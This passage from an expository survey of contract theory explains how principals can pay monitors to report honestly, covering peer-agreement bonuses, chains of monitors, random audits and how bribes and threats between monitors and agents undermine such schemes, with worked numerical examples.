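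With limited liability, Ann can't charge the fines. At the minimum bonus of $10, each monitor earns an average of $8 for $3 worth of effort, a rent of $5. Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, notes that his setting differs from Crémer and McLean's because it has limited liability and because his experts must work for their information, while their bidders already have it. He finds that a decision maker can minimize her costs by paying only when all the experts' reports match. Adding careless experts is a poor substitute for hiring careful ones. For any decision, two experts who are each right three-quarters of the time are more useful than three who are each right two-thirds of the time.

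Some organisations already reward people for agreeing with others' judgements. Azrieli cites a 2013 trial at the US National Science Foundation in which grant applicants ranked one another's proposals. The foundation adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how well his judgements matched the group's. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a client can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match.

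*Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) works out how often a client should double-check workers' answers. In its example, a social media site pays workers to say whether images break its rules. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents, and 95% of images are acceptable. Suppose the site sends one image in a hundred to a second worker and pays only when the two agree on those images. It must then pay $2.11 when both approve an image and $40 when both flag it. Without the larger payment for flagging, a worker could do better by approving every image without looking.

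Under this contract, an honest worker averages 4 cents an image however rarely the site double-checks, because the site can raise the bonuses to compensate. It therefore needs to pay a second worker for very few images. But the site would gain by hiding the second worker's report and keeping the $40. If it can't commit to revealing these reports, it has to pay workers unless it can show a mismatch. It must then double-check more often, which raises its average cost to about 10 cents an image.

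Paying for several images together makes guessing less attractive. If workers trust the site and it pays them only when all ten images match, a worker who guesses on all ten earns on average 1/1,024 of what an honest worker earns. The site's average payment falls to just over 2 cents an image, so workers keep almost no rent.

### Agreement without looking

These calculations assume that each monitor expects the other to look. With Ann's $12 bonus, Bob's best choice depends on what he thinks Carol will do:

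| What Bob does | Carol tests honestly | Carol tosses a coin | Carol always says "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests honestly | $6.60 | $3 | $3 |
| Tosses a coin | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Always says "clean" | $6 | $6 | $12 |

If Bob expects Carol to toss a coin, testing costs him $3 and doesn't improve his chance of matching her, so both tossing coins is an equilibrium. Another is both always saying "clean", in which case Ann would pay $24 a day for reports that contain no information. Bob and Carol would get $12 each, nearly twice what they would keep by being honest.

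If Bob has only slight doubts about Carol, a larger bonus makes him more willing to test. But if he thinks there is more than a three-in-eight chance that she always says "clean", no bonus will make him test, because saying "clean" himself will match her more often than testing would.

The image workers face a similar temptation. Two workers who flagged every image would average 40 cents each per image, while honest workers earn 2 cents after subtracting the cost of their effort. The site would soon notice that no images were being approved. Two workers who approved every image would earn slightly more than honest workers and be much harder to catch, since they would be right 95% of the time.

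Azrieli acknowledges this problem but argues that monitors who can't communicate may struggle to settle on an answer. Bob would have to guess whether Carol was going to say "clean" or "polluted", and testing gives them both something to agree on. This defence works best when neither answer stands out, so it is weaker for the images, where "acceptable" is the obvious guess.

Economists have known about unwanted equilibria in contracts with several agents since at least 1984. Glover describes early remedies that gave the agents more messages to send. Some of these contracts allowed infinitely many messages, so that under the unwanted plans nobody had a best message to choose. He doubts that we can learn much about real institutions from such devices, and prefers simpler contracts in which an agent can confess without punishment.

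### How a small doubt can spread

Even monitors who want to coordinate on the truth may be unable to. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, imagine two investigators who must find out whether a defendant is guilty. They earn the same reward whichever verdict they agree on. Call them Bob and Carol, and suppose there is a 1% chance that Bob is the defendant's friend and will say "innocent" whatever he finds.

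The trouble comes from what Bob and Carol know about each other. The possible circumstances are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Circumstance 0 has a 1% chance, and each later one is slightly less likely than the last. Bob is the defendant's friend only in circumstance 0. He can recognise that circumstance, but he can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Carol can't tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3.

In circumstances 0 and 1, Carol thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bob is the friend. "Innocent" is then the answer most likely to match his, whatever the evidence, so she gives it without investigating. In circumstances 1 and 2, Bob has no bias, but he thinks circumstance 1 is slightly more likely than 2. Carol says "innocent" in circumstance 1 regardless of the evidence, so he says it too. The same reasoning applies in every later circumstance, so both investigators always say "innocent", although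 98% of the time both know that Bob is not the friend. A smaller initial chance of bias would not help. Nor would a larger reward, if the friend cared enough about an acquittal.

Pei and Strulovici repair the scheme by having the court convict only if both investigators say "guilty" and pay more for agreement on "guilty" than on "innocent". With rewards of $20 and $10, and leaving aside the cost of investigating, Carol will now report any evidence of guilt she finds as long as she sees at least a one-in-three chance that Bob will too. It therefore takes much stronger suspicion to change her answer. Suspicion can keep spreading only if each circumstance is less than half as likely as the one before, so all the affected circumstances together would have a probability below 2%.

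An investigator who wants a conviction can't get one alone under this rule. If the defendant is innocent and Carol will say so, the investigator does better to agree with her and collect the reward. The full contract adds a message to handle investigators who want a conviction and find investigating very expensive.

This contract preserves an equilibrium in which the investigators almost always tell the truth, but it doesn't remove the one in which nobody studies the evidence. Pei and Strulovici prove that no contract can remove it if studying the evidence takes effort, the monitors don't care about the truth, and their pay depends only on their reports. If Carol's report doesn't depend on the evidence, no pay scale based on the two reports can reward Bob for studying it.

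### Starting from something the principal knows

Ann therefore needs a fact that doesn't come from a paid monitor, such as whether a team's joint project succeeded. *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) describes a scheme that offers each worker a large bonus for reporting a free-rider, payable only if the team succeeds. A worker who expects colleagues to shirk then prefers to work and watch them. Since everyone can foresee this, everyone works and nobody needs to watch.

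Ichihashi and colleagues start from the principal's own expertise. They place tasks along a line, with each point in one of two conditions. Moving along the line, the condition stays the same until a shock redraws it at random. If shocks arrive at rate *λ*, two points a distance *d* apart are in the same condition with probability

½(1 + *e*^(−*λd*)).

Nearby tasks are therefore more likely to match than distant ones. The principal can see the condition at one end of the line without asking anyone, as a lead engineer might understand the core of a project.

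Suppose the bed at the end of the line is beside Ann's restaurant and she can see whether it is clean. Bob's bed is next, and Carol's is after that. Neighbouring beds match on 80% of days, as before, so Ann's bed matches Carol's on 68%.

Ann wants a contract that doesn't rely on Bob and Carol trusting each other to follow the plan. To test a contract, Ichihashi and colleagues cross out any choice that leaves someone worse off than an alternative would, whatever the others do. They then assume that nobody makes those choices, and cross out any others that have become worse than an alternative. They accept the contract only if effort by everyone is all that remains at the end.

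Ann begins with Bob. She pays him $10.10 whenever his report matches what she saw at her own bed. Testing costs him $3, but it raises his chance of a match from 50% to 80%, which adds $3.03 to his expected pay. Bob therefore tests, whatever Carol does.

She then pays Carol $10.10 whenever Carol's report matches Bob's. Carol can work out that Bob will test, so testing is worth $3.03 to her as well. If Bob might be making up his reports, she could gain nothing by testing. A third monitor, further along the shore, could rely on Carol in the same way.

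Using a later monitor in this chain to check an earlier one doesn't help. Bob has to be willing to test before anyone has ruled out that Carol will shirk, and if she shirks she could report anything. If his bonus depended on her report, it would have to be large enough to motivate him even when the report was uninformative. Ichihashi and colleagues show that Ann can always make Bob's bonus independent of Carol's report without paying more.

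### What the chain costs

The order matters too. This table compares the average daily pay Ann needs to offer under different arrangements, leaving out the few extra cents that break ties:

| Arrangement | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann checks Bob, and Bob checks Carol | $8.00 | $8.00 | $16.00 |
| Ann checks both | $8.00 | $11.33 | $19.33 |
| Ann checks Carol, then both women check Bob | $6.40 | $11.33 | $17.73 |
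| Ann and Carol check Bob, and Bob checks Carol | $6.40 | $8.00 | $14.40 |

Bob's bed is a better guide to Carol's than Ann's is, so Bob can check Carol more cheaply than Ann can. Starting with Carol would give Ann an extra report to compare with Bob's, but this saves less than it costs to motivate Carol directly. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that a chain running outwards from the principal is the cheapest robust arrangement for any number of agents. If *c* is the cost of effort, a link of length *d* costs the principal *c*(1 + *e*^(*λd*)) on average. This cost rises at an increasing rate with length, so two equal links are cheaper than a short and a long one covering the same total distance.

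The last arrangement is cheaper still, because Ann pays Bob only when all three observations match, which is better evidence that he tested. But Bob and Carol now each have a reason to test only if the other does. If Carol tosses a coin, testing adds only $1.50 to Bob's expected pay, so he stops testing. Carol can't improve her chance of matching Bob if he tosses a coin. Ann could end up paying them $7.50 a day on average and learning nothing. The chain costs her $1.60 a day more, but it rules this out.

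Bohren and Kravitz, by contrast, find it cheaper for image workers to check one another as equals than for some to specialise in checking. But they require only that honest work be one possible equilibrium, and by that standard mutual checking is also cheaper in Ichihashi and colleagues' model.

The chain still requires Carol to be confident in Bob. With a bonus of $10.10, she will test only if she is at least 99% sure that Bob tests. If she thought there was a 10% chance that he was careless or had a private reason to invent a result, Ann would have to raise her bonus to at least $11.11. Each monitor further down the chain must also trust the reasoning of everyone above them.

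### The pull towards familiar tasks

Ann may also be able to choose which beds Bob and Carol test. If they both tested the bed beside her restaurant, honest reports would always match, and she could motivate them for $6 each. But she already knows that bed's condition. She learns most by spreading Bob and Carol out along the shore, where their reports are harder to check against each other.

Ichihashi and colleagues show that a principal who balances these aims will place her agents closer together, and closer to her own expertise, than she would if she could observe their effort. In one of their examples, four agents share a line of length 1. Coverage is best with the farthest agent at 0.89, but the principal places that agent at 0.63 because she also has to motivate the team. A research team organised this way would know its leader's speciality well and neglect the unfamiliar parts of the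 project. When agents find effort easy, mutual checking can instead push most of them further from the principal than the best coverage would.

Ann can avoid most of this problem by keeping assignments secret. On 98 of every 100 days, she sends Bob and Carol to their usual beds and pays them nothing. On one of the other two days she sends both to Bob's bed, and on the other she sends both to Carol's. Neither knows where the other has gone, unless they are sent to an unusual bed, in which case they can work out that the other is there too.

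Ann checks the visitor against her own bed, using a bonus large enough to make testing worthwhile whatever the other person does. She then pays the person whose usual bed it is $600 for matching the visitor. When Bob goes to his usual bed, Carol has a 1 in 99 chance of being there. He knows that she will test if she is, so testing would then raise his chance of matching her from 50% to 100%. A test is therefore worth $3.03 to him on average, so he tests every time.

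Ann now pays about $12.20 a day in total instead of $16, and her monitors are in the best places on 98 days out of 100. By making the shared days rarer and the bonus larger, she can bring the cost as close as she likes to $12, the amount she would pay if both monitors tested the bed beside her restaurant. Like Rahman's secret tests, the scheme relies on rare, very large payments and on secrecy. It fails if Ann can't afford the $600 or if Bob can see from his bed whether Carol is on the shore. Ichihashi and colleagues add that agents who share a laboratory, equipment or a schedule may easily discover one another's assignments.

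Their model also assumes there is no collusion, which they consider reasonable for people who work remotely and communicate only through formal reports. On Ann's shore, Bob could tell Carol what he found. She could copy his report, collect $10.10 every day and never test her bed, while Bob would lose nothing. Ann might become suspicious if their reports never differed, since the beds differ on one day in five. But Carol could copy him on most days and disagree on the rest, and she would still have enough left over to pay Bob for his help.

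## What if the agent bribes or threatens the monitor?

Economists call a deal like Bob and Carol's *collusion*, meaning a private arrangement between two monitors, or between a monitor and the agent, at the principal's expense. The contracts so far assume that each person decides alone. If two people can exchange money or favours in secret, the principal must also consider what they would choose together.

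Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studies this problem in an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent. His examples include a PhD adviser with a student, and a restaurant owner with a maître d' and a waiter. In his main illustration, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. Inspecting takes the engineer no effort. If secret payments are impossible, the owner can reduce the worker's pay after a bad report and pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves him no reason to lie.

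Suppose the worker earns $100 after a good report and $60 after a bad one, and the engineer earns $50 either way. Their combined pay is $150 after a good report and $110 after a bad one, so the worker can offer the engineer $20 to call bad parts good, and both gain. The owner could remove this temptation by paying the engineer $40 more for a bad report, but then the engineer would call every sample bad. To stop the engineer from lying, either on his own or for a bribe, the owner must keep both the engineer's pay and the combined pay the same whatever the report. The worker's pay is the combined pay minus the engineer's, so it can't depend on the report either, and he has no reason to make good parts. Tirole concludes that the owner would not hire the engineer at all.

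This result holds only if the monitor can report anything and the owner sees only the delivery. If she later observes an outcome linked to quality, she can base the engineer's pay on it.

Tirole thought most secret payments would be favours rather than cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little. Long relationships make such exchanges easier to enforce. Tirole suggested that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why some civil servants move from post to post.

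### The price of silence

Tirole published a fuller model in 1986. In it, the supervisor has hard evidence, so the reward for presenting that evidence only has to be larger than any bribe.

Let *D* be the agent's *stake*, the amount he loses if the evidence comes out. He will pay at most *D* to suppress it. A secret payment may lose some of its value on the way, because it takes the form of free meals or carries a risk of discovery. If each dollar the agent spends is worth *k* dollars to the monitor, the best possible bribe is worth *kD* to him. He therefore hands over the evidence if his reward *R* satisfies

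*R* ≥ *kD*.

The thieving waiter had $100 at stake, so the reward must again be at least $100 if he can pay Bob in cash. If he can offer only drinks and swapped shifts, which are worth 60 cents to Bob for each dollar they cost the waiter, a reward of $60 is enough.

Evidence may not be worth this price. Suppose Ann would pay up to $1,500 to have her dining room repainted. The job costs the painter $600 if the walls are sound and $1,000 if they are damp. The two cases are equally likely, and only the painter knows which is true. Without a monitor, Ann does best to offer $1,000, because an offer of $600 would get the room painted only half the time.

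Bob can inspect the walls at no cost to himself. When they are sound, he finds proof half the time, and Ann can then pay $600. An honest Bob would save her $400 one time in four, or $100 on average. But the painter loses the same $400, so Ann has to compete with his bribe:

| Value to Bob of each dollar the painter spends | Reward Ann must pay for proof | Ann's average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 |
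| 25 cents | $100 | $75 |
| 60 cents | $240 | $40 |
| $1 | $400 | $0 |

If bribes keep their full value, Ann gives Bob everything that his proof saves her. She could recover the money by cutting his basic wage, but more of his pay would then depend on an uncertain reward, and the supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk. She could also order a smaller job whenever there is no proof. A painter with sound walls would then gain less by hiding their condition, but some damp walls would stay unpainted.

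Evidence about effort can be cheaper to protect from bribes and threats. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion doesn't raise the principal's costs when a supervisor has hard evidence of an agent's effort. This is plausible partly because the principal never has to pay a reward for proof of slacking if the threat of exposure keeps everyone working. The painter, by contrast, can't change the condition of the walls, so proof of it will keep turning up and Ann will have to pay each time.

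The agent can also pay the monitor not to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs Bob $10, and Ann offers the $240 reward from the table. If the walls are sound, an inspection earns him $120 on average, or $110 after the cost. The painter expects to lose $200 if Bob inspects, so he can offer Bob favours worth $120 not to. Ann has to raise the reward to $260 to prevent this. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) find that a principal generally needs a wider gap between the pay for evidence and the pay for an empty report to stop such deals. The principal can ignore the deals if inspection is cheap and likely to produce information.

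### Should the principal tolerate some bribes?

A contract is *collusion-proof* if the monitor and agent cannot gain from any private deal between them. According to the *collusion-proofness principle*, under certain conditions the principal loses nothing by considering only such contracts.

Suppose Bob can take cash and Ann offers him only $100 for proof that the walls are sound. He hides the proof, the painter collects $1,000 from Ann, and the painter gives Bob $250 of it. Ann could instead have offered to pay the painter $750 and Bob $250 whenever Bob produces proof. The two men would then gain nothing by hiding it, and Ann would learn the truth about her walls for the same $1,000. She can write the result of any deal she can predict into the contract in this way.

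The argument fails if Ann doesn't know whom she is dealing with. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To prevent bribery, she must reward both kinds for refusing a bribe, although the honest ones would have refused anyway.

If a dollar in bribes is worth 60 cents to the inspector, the $240 reward leaves Ann with $160 of the $400 that each proof saves. If she offers no reward, she keeps the full $400 when the inspector is honest and nothing when he is dishonest. She therefore does better to tolerate bribery if more than 40% of inspectors are honest. This policy is hard to defend in public, and it assumes that honest inspectors stay honest while their colleagues collect bribes. Kofman and Lawarree also take into account that tolerating bribery weakens deterrence, since agents know that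 some auditors take bribes.

### An outside auditor

Ann might instead hire someone to check on Bob now and then. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish internal auditors, who may collude with a manager, from external auditors, who are honest but expensive.

Suppose the manager of Ann's second restaurant has padded his expenses and will have to pay $1,000 if anyone proves it. Bob, the internal auditor, finds the proof. If he reports that all is well, there is a probability *γ* that Ann sends an outside auditor, who always finds the truth. Bob then loses a job worth $4,000 to him. The manager escapes only if the outsider stays away, so he will pay Bob up to 1,000(1 − *γ*). Bob expects to lose 4,000*γ*. The deal fails if

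4,000*γ* ≥ 1,000(1 − *γ*),

so Ann must send the outsider after at least 20% of clean reports. At $300 for each audit, this costs her an average of $60 per clean report, and she doesn't have to reward Bob.

If Ann doubles the manager's penalty to $2,000, he can offer a larger bribe, and she must audit a third of clean reports, at an average cost of $100. Kofman and Lawarree find that this makes the harshest deterrence undesirable, even if punishments have no limit and auditing is free. Becker's cheap combination of rare checks and enormous penalties is therefore less attractive when the monitor takes bribes.

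The outside auditor serves as Hurwicz's intervenor. The model assumes she is honest, but a manager with $2,000 at stake would have a reason to bribe or threaten her.

### Fines that only change the price

In 1995, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png asked how a regulator should pay a factory pollution inspector who might take a bribe. In their model, the inspector chooses how hard to look for pollution, and the prospect of a bribe can be a reason to look.

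Suppose the fine for pollution is $1,000 and the inspector gets a 20% commission, or $200. If the two sides agree a bribe instead, the authorities might find out. Allowing for the odds, this risk costs each side $100. The inspector won't accept less than $300, the factory won't pay more than $900, and they meet halfway at $600. The table shows how several reforms would change the outcome:

| Rules | Bribe | What the inspector gains on average | What the factory loses on average |
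|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | $600 | $500 | $700 |
| Inspector's expected penalty rises to $200 | $650 | $450 | $750 |
| Factory's expected penalty rises to $200 | $550 | $450 | $750 |
| Commission rises to 60% | $800 | $700 | $900 |
| Commission rises to 80% | None | $800 | $1,000 |

A moderately tougher penalty for the inspector raises the bribe without stopping it, because he passes part of his extra risk on to the factory. Being caught now costs the factory more, but the inspector gains less from catching it, so he may look less carefully. Pollution could therefore rise or fall. Bribery stops only when the commission and the two expected penalties add up to the fine.

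A higher commission makes the inspector look harder, even when it is too low to end bribery. Mookherjee and Png argue that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate him, and that the regulator should pay him enough to refuse them. But this works only if the inspector can't fake the evidence. If he could fake a pollution reading, an 80% commission would let him demand money from clean factories too.

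### What the monitor doesn't know

Tirole's engineer was useless because his evidence was soft, so he and the worker could agree on whichever report paid them most. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that such a supervisor becomes useful if he doesn't know everything about the agent, because he must then offer a bribe without knowing exactly what kind of agent he is bribing.

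Suppose Ann now has several rooms to paint, and each costs the painter $100 more if the walls are damp. Bob has only a hunch about the walls, and the painter knows what it is. A painter with sound walls can claim that they are damp and keep the extra $100 a room, so Ann must pay him that much to admit the truth. To limit this extra payment, called a rent, she orders fewer rooms from painters who report damp walls, especially when Bob thinks the walls are sound. Say she orders eight rooms from such a painter if Bob reports "probably damp" and five if he reports "probably sound". A painter with sound walls then earns a rent of $800 or $500, so he would pay Bob up to $300 to report "probably damp" instead of "probably sound".

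Ann can match the bribe by paying Bob $300 when he reports "probably sound" and the painter then admits that the walls are sound. If Bob's hunch is right three times in four, she can keep his average pay the same by charging him $900 when the painter instead says they are damp.

But Bob now has a reason to avoid the $900 charge. He could agree with the painter to report "probably damp" whenever the walls turn out to be damp, which would save him $225 on average. However, he has to offer this deal before he knows whether the walls are damp. Under the deal, a painter who claims damp walls gets eight rooms instead of five, so a painter with sound walls would also claim they were damp unless Bob raised that painter's rent from $500 to $800. That costs Bob $300 three times in four, which is also $225 on average, so he gains nothing.

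If Bob could always tell whether the walls were damp, he would offer the deal only when they were and avoid the extra cost. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that a perfectly informed supervisor is therefore as useless to the principal as one who knows nothing, and that the principal does best with a partly informed supervisor. Asseyer (2020) studies a principal who can influence how much the supervisor learns.

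Under the scheme, Bob risks losing $900 for a chance to gain $300. If he doesn't mind risk, Ann does as well as if she had his hunch herself. If he dislikes risk, she has to compensate him for it or make his pay vary less. An earlier paper by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, shows that the best contract with soft evidence matches one from a simpler model with hard evidence and costly side payments. This helps to justify the factor *k*, which earlier models had assumed. Even cash bribes can lose value, because the people arranging them don't fully know each other's circumstances.

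### A price the briber can't see

Ann can also create this kind of ignorance deliberately. In 2018, Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang proposed making a monitor's pay random and telling only the monitor what it is, so the agent doesn't know how large a bribe to offer.

The waiter in the earlier example can take $40 from the till, but ends up $60 worse off if Bob reports him. Suppose Bob sees every theft, and Ann pays him a fixed bonus of $80 a night, which he loses if she discovers that he hid one. She discovers it half the time, so silence costs Bob $40 on average. The waiter would have to give Bob everything he stole to keep him quiet, so he has no reason to steal, but Ann has to pay the $80 every night.

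Instead, Bob could draw a card in private each evening. On 40% of nights it gives him the $80 bonus, and on the rest it gives him nothing. The waiter then has two sensible bribes to consider:

| Bribe | Bob drew no bonus (60% of nights) | Bob drew the bonus (40% of nights) | Waiter's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few cents | Accepts; waiter gains about $40 | Refuses; waiter loses $60 | About $0 |
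| $40 | Accepts; waiter gains $0 | Accepts; waiter gains $0 | $0 |

Stealing is no more attractive than before, but the average bonus has fallen from $80 to $32. Spreading the bonus over many levels between $0 and $80 could reduce the average to about $19.

The waiter must not be able to learn what Bob drew. If Bob can show him a blank card before the theft, the waiter will steal on those nights and pay Bob a few dollars to keep quiet. Ortner and Chassang also find that the value of random pay depends on what the monitor and the agent already know about each other. If the waiter is already unsure how scrupulous Bob is, drawing cards may add little.

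### Friday tells Robinson

Rahman's contract also relies on Robinson not knowing Friday's orders. If Friday tells him what they are, both men can rest. Robinson sends the report that matches the orders, and the principal pays them as if they had obeyed her.

Robinson could believe Friday's tip under the original contract. If Friday is told to work, he earns $1 on average when Robinson reports "good" and nothing when Robinson reports "bad", so he wants Robinson to know the truth. If he is told to shirk, he earns nothing either way, so he has no reason to lie.

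Rahman gives a second set of payments that removes this trust by letting Friday profit from some of Robinson's mistakes. For example, if Friday has orders to shirk and Robinson has orders to monitor but wrongly reports "good", Friday gets $10. With the same probabilities as before, Friday's average pay now depends on his tip as follows, if Robinson believes it and reports accordingly:

| Friday's orders | Original contract: he says "work" | Original contract: he says "shirk" | New contract: he says "work" | New contract: he says "shirk" |
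|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Shirk | $0 | $0 | $1.50 | $0.50 |

Under the new contract, Friday never gains by telling Robinson the truth, and he loses $1 by doing so when he has orders to shirk. Robinson therefore has no reason to believe him. This protection raises the principal's average daily wage bill from $1.10 to $2.05 when both men obey.

The new contract deters Friday from telling Robinson his orders for free, but Rahman concedes that nothing can stop Robinson from buying that information. When Friday has orders to shirk, a correct "bad" report earns Robinson $5 or $10. He could promise Friday $2 of it, which more than covers the $1 Friday loses by telling the truth. Friday can't collect the $2 by lying, because Robinson earns nothing from a wrong report.

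Rahman's other reply is to add the second worker, Saturday, which he says makes collusion-proof incentives possible. Since the three men pay only one another, they can't get more money from the principal by agreeing on a false report. They could still agree to rest, so the arrangement is more convincing for a partnership that keeps its own revenue, like the one Alchian and Demsetz had in mind, because members who rested would also lose the output.

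Rahman treats collusion as a further problem to add to his model, and points out that its likelihood depends on whether people can communicate. Airport screeners can often talk to their testers, and waiters to the person who counts the till.

### Threats are cheaper than bribes

An agent who bribes a monitor has to pay every time, but a successful threat may cost him nothing because he never has to carry it out.

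The threat can be implicit. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor and an agent can collude without any side deal if the monitor expects to profit from keeping the job and the agent can influence whether the monitor keeps it. An auditor might overlook a problem because the managers she audits have a say in reappointing her. Whether the managers can credibly threaten her depends on how the owners would interpret a quarrel, and owners who already suspect that auditors and managers collude may interpret it differently from owners who expect honesty.

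In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) examine threats by an agent against a witness. They argue that promises of anonymity often fail because very few people could have made the complaint. If two police officers are on patrol and one misbehaves, only the other can report it.

Suppose Ann's head chef can take $500 a month in kickbacks from a supplier, and only his assistant would know. An investigation would cost a guilty chef $1,000. The assistant would gain $100 if Ann investigated him, but the chef threatens to damage the assistant's career if there is ever an investigation. That damage would cost her much more than $100, and carrying out the threat would cost him $1,000 in trouble and risk.

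If Ann investigates every complaint and nothing else, the chef will know that any investigation came from his assistant, so he can threaten to punish her if one happens. The assistant then stays silent, Ann never investigates, and the chef never has to carry out his threat. Paying the assistant a reward for complaining won't help if the chef can threaten her with a punishment that outweighs it.

Ann can protect the assistant by sometimes investigating without a complaint. The chef then can't be sure that she spoke, and he must pay for his threat even when she has kept quiet. The table shows his average monthly loss if he steals:

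| Chance of investigation after a complaint | Chance without a complaint | Loss if he lets her complain | Loss if he silences her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 50% | 10% | $500 | $200 |
| 50% | 25% | $500 | $500 |
| 100% | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the third row, there is a 25% chance of an investigation even if the assistant stays silent. An investigation costs the chef $1,000, and he must spend another $1,000 on punishing his assistant. His average loss of $500 equals what he gains from the kickbacks, so he might as well be honest. In general, if an investigation costs him *L* and retaliation costs him *c*, threats stop being worthwhile once the chance of an investigation after a complaint is no more than (1 + *c*/*L*) times the chance without a complaint. Here *c* and *L* are equal, so the limit is twice the chance without a complaint.

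The third row shows why Ann may want to ignore half the complaints. If she investigated all of them, she would have to investigate half the chefs with no complaint against them to keep the same ratio. At $200 per investigation, she would spend an average of $100 a month on each honest chef instead of $50.

The drawback is smaller when retaliation is harder. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, the payoffs imply investigating half of all complaints and only about 5% of cases without a complaint, because silencing the monitor requires a threat that would harm the agent almost nine times as much as an investigation.

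A principal may find it hard to ignore a complaint she has read, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest scrambling the messages before they reach her. A survey program could discard some complaints at random and record others that nobody made. Rahman's principal also acts at random, but to find out whether the monitor looked. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the monitor sees the misconduct without effort, and the randomness protects the monitor when she reports it.

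If the authorities already catch guilty agents reliably, adding random investigations of people with no complaint against them can increase corruption, because harm to innocent people makes honesty less rewarding. The protection that helps honest witnesses also makes it safer for malicious ones to accuse innocent agents.

Intimidation also makes complaints hard to interpret. In a 2002 analysis of eBay's feedback system, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite as an example of retaliatory threats, 99.1% of ratings were positive. A principal who receives no complaints may have honest agents or frightened monitors, and she can't tell which from the complaint rate under a single policy.

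She can learn more by raising both rates of investigation in the same proportion. Suppose she investigates 20% of complaints and 10% of other cases, and then doubles both rates. An agent who is investigated learns as much about whether the monitor complained as he did before, so if he behaves as before, he has no reason to change his threats. If the share of monitors who complain falls from 30% to 18%, the share of corrupt agents must have fallen by at least 12 percentage points. The same is true if complaints rise by 12 points, because such an increase in investigations can reduce corruption but not increase it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise principals to start with enough random investigations to make monitors willing to complain, and then to raise both rates together.

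## Does adding more layers of monitors help?

The outside auditor who checked Bob's reports was honest by assumption. A corrupt auditor could still deter some bribery, because Bob would have to pay her to keep quiet. *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* (Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, 1992) models this possibility. An inspector who negotiates a bribe has to allow for the chance that somebody will catch him taking it, and that he will then have to negotiate a second bribe to pay that person.

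*Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* (Mishra, 2000) applies this set-up to an inspector with a corrupt superior. Suppose the inspector has proof that a factory should pay a $1,000 fine. If nobody checks on him, the factory can outbid any reward below $1,000. Now suppose he has a superior who catches bribe-takers half the time. The penalty for taking a bribe is $1,000, but she always accepts $500 to keep quiet. Taking a bribe therefore costs the inspector $250 on average, and he will report the factory if his reward is more than $750. In general, the reward must exceed *f* − *qg*/2, where *f* is the factory's fine, *g* is the penalty for taking a bribe and *q* is the chance that the superior catches him.

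A third official could catch the superior in the same way. She would then expect to lose $250 on average by taking the inspector's money, so she would hold out for $625 instead of $500. Repeating the calculation for longer chains gives these figures:

| Who may catch the inspector | What a bribe costs him on average | Reward that keeps him honest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | Over $1,000 |
| One corrupt superior | $250 | Over $750 |
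| Two corrupt superiors, one above the other | $312.50 | Over $687.50 |
| An endless chain of corrupt superiors | $333 | Over $667 |
| One honest superior | $500 | Over $500 |

Each new layer adds less than the one before, and even an endless chain of corrupt superiors deters the inspector less than one honest superior would.

These figures assume that superiors catch bribe-takers without effort. In Mishra's full model, catching them takes effort, and a superior's only reward for it is the bribes she collects. If inspectors became honest, she would stop looking, so some bribery has to continue. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998) finds a similar problem in tax collection. If auditors' rewards depend on the evasion they detect, no number of layers can sustain truthful reporting in the long run, but rewards tied to the tax collected can sustain it.

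That paper also supports a more hopeful conclusion from Basu and colleagues, that a small reward can stop a large flow of bribes. Each official in the chain usually gets only a small part of the money, so the reward only has to exceed that part. If ten officials share $1,000 equally, a reward just over $100 is enough to exceed any one official's share. But the others could respond by giving him a larger share. The officials in these models also can't accuse anyone without proof.

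### Rounds of peer auditing

In Levine and Modica's ring of auditors, members check whether their neighbours carried out the previous audit. The model leaves out bribes between neighbours. An auditor gains nothing by punishing a neighbour, while the punishment costs the neighbour $100 in the earlier example. If bribes were possible, the neighbour could pay the auditor $1 to skip the punishment, and both would be better off.

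Levine and Modica consider a deal among all the members. Once everyone has contributed to the common cause, the remaining audits only cost the members money, so they would like to cancel them. In the example, there is a one-in-four chance of another round, in which each member would spend $10 on an audit and lose another $10 on average to mistaken punishment. Counting later rounds, each member expects to lose about $6.67. If meeting to cancel the audits cost each member less than that, they would do it, and since everyone could foresee this, the threat of audits would deter nobody. The group therefore benefits from making later meetings difficult. Levine and Modica's extreme example is a rule that everyone must smash their phones after the first meeting.

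They also advise against having two members audit each other repeatedly, because the pair can agree to skip the work and lose almost nothing. The group does best with the lowest chance of another round that still makes auditing worthwhile, since every extra round takes effort and punishes some innocent people.

### A chain with bribes and false accusations

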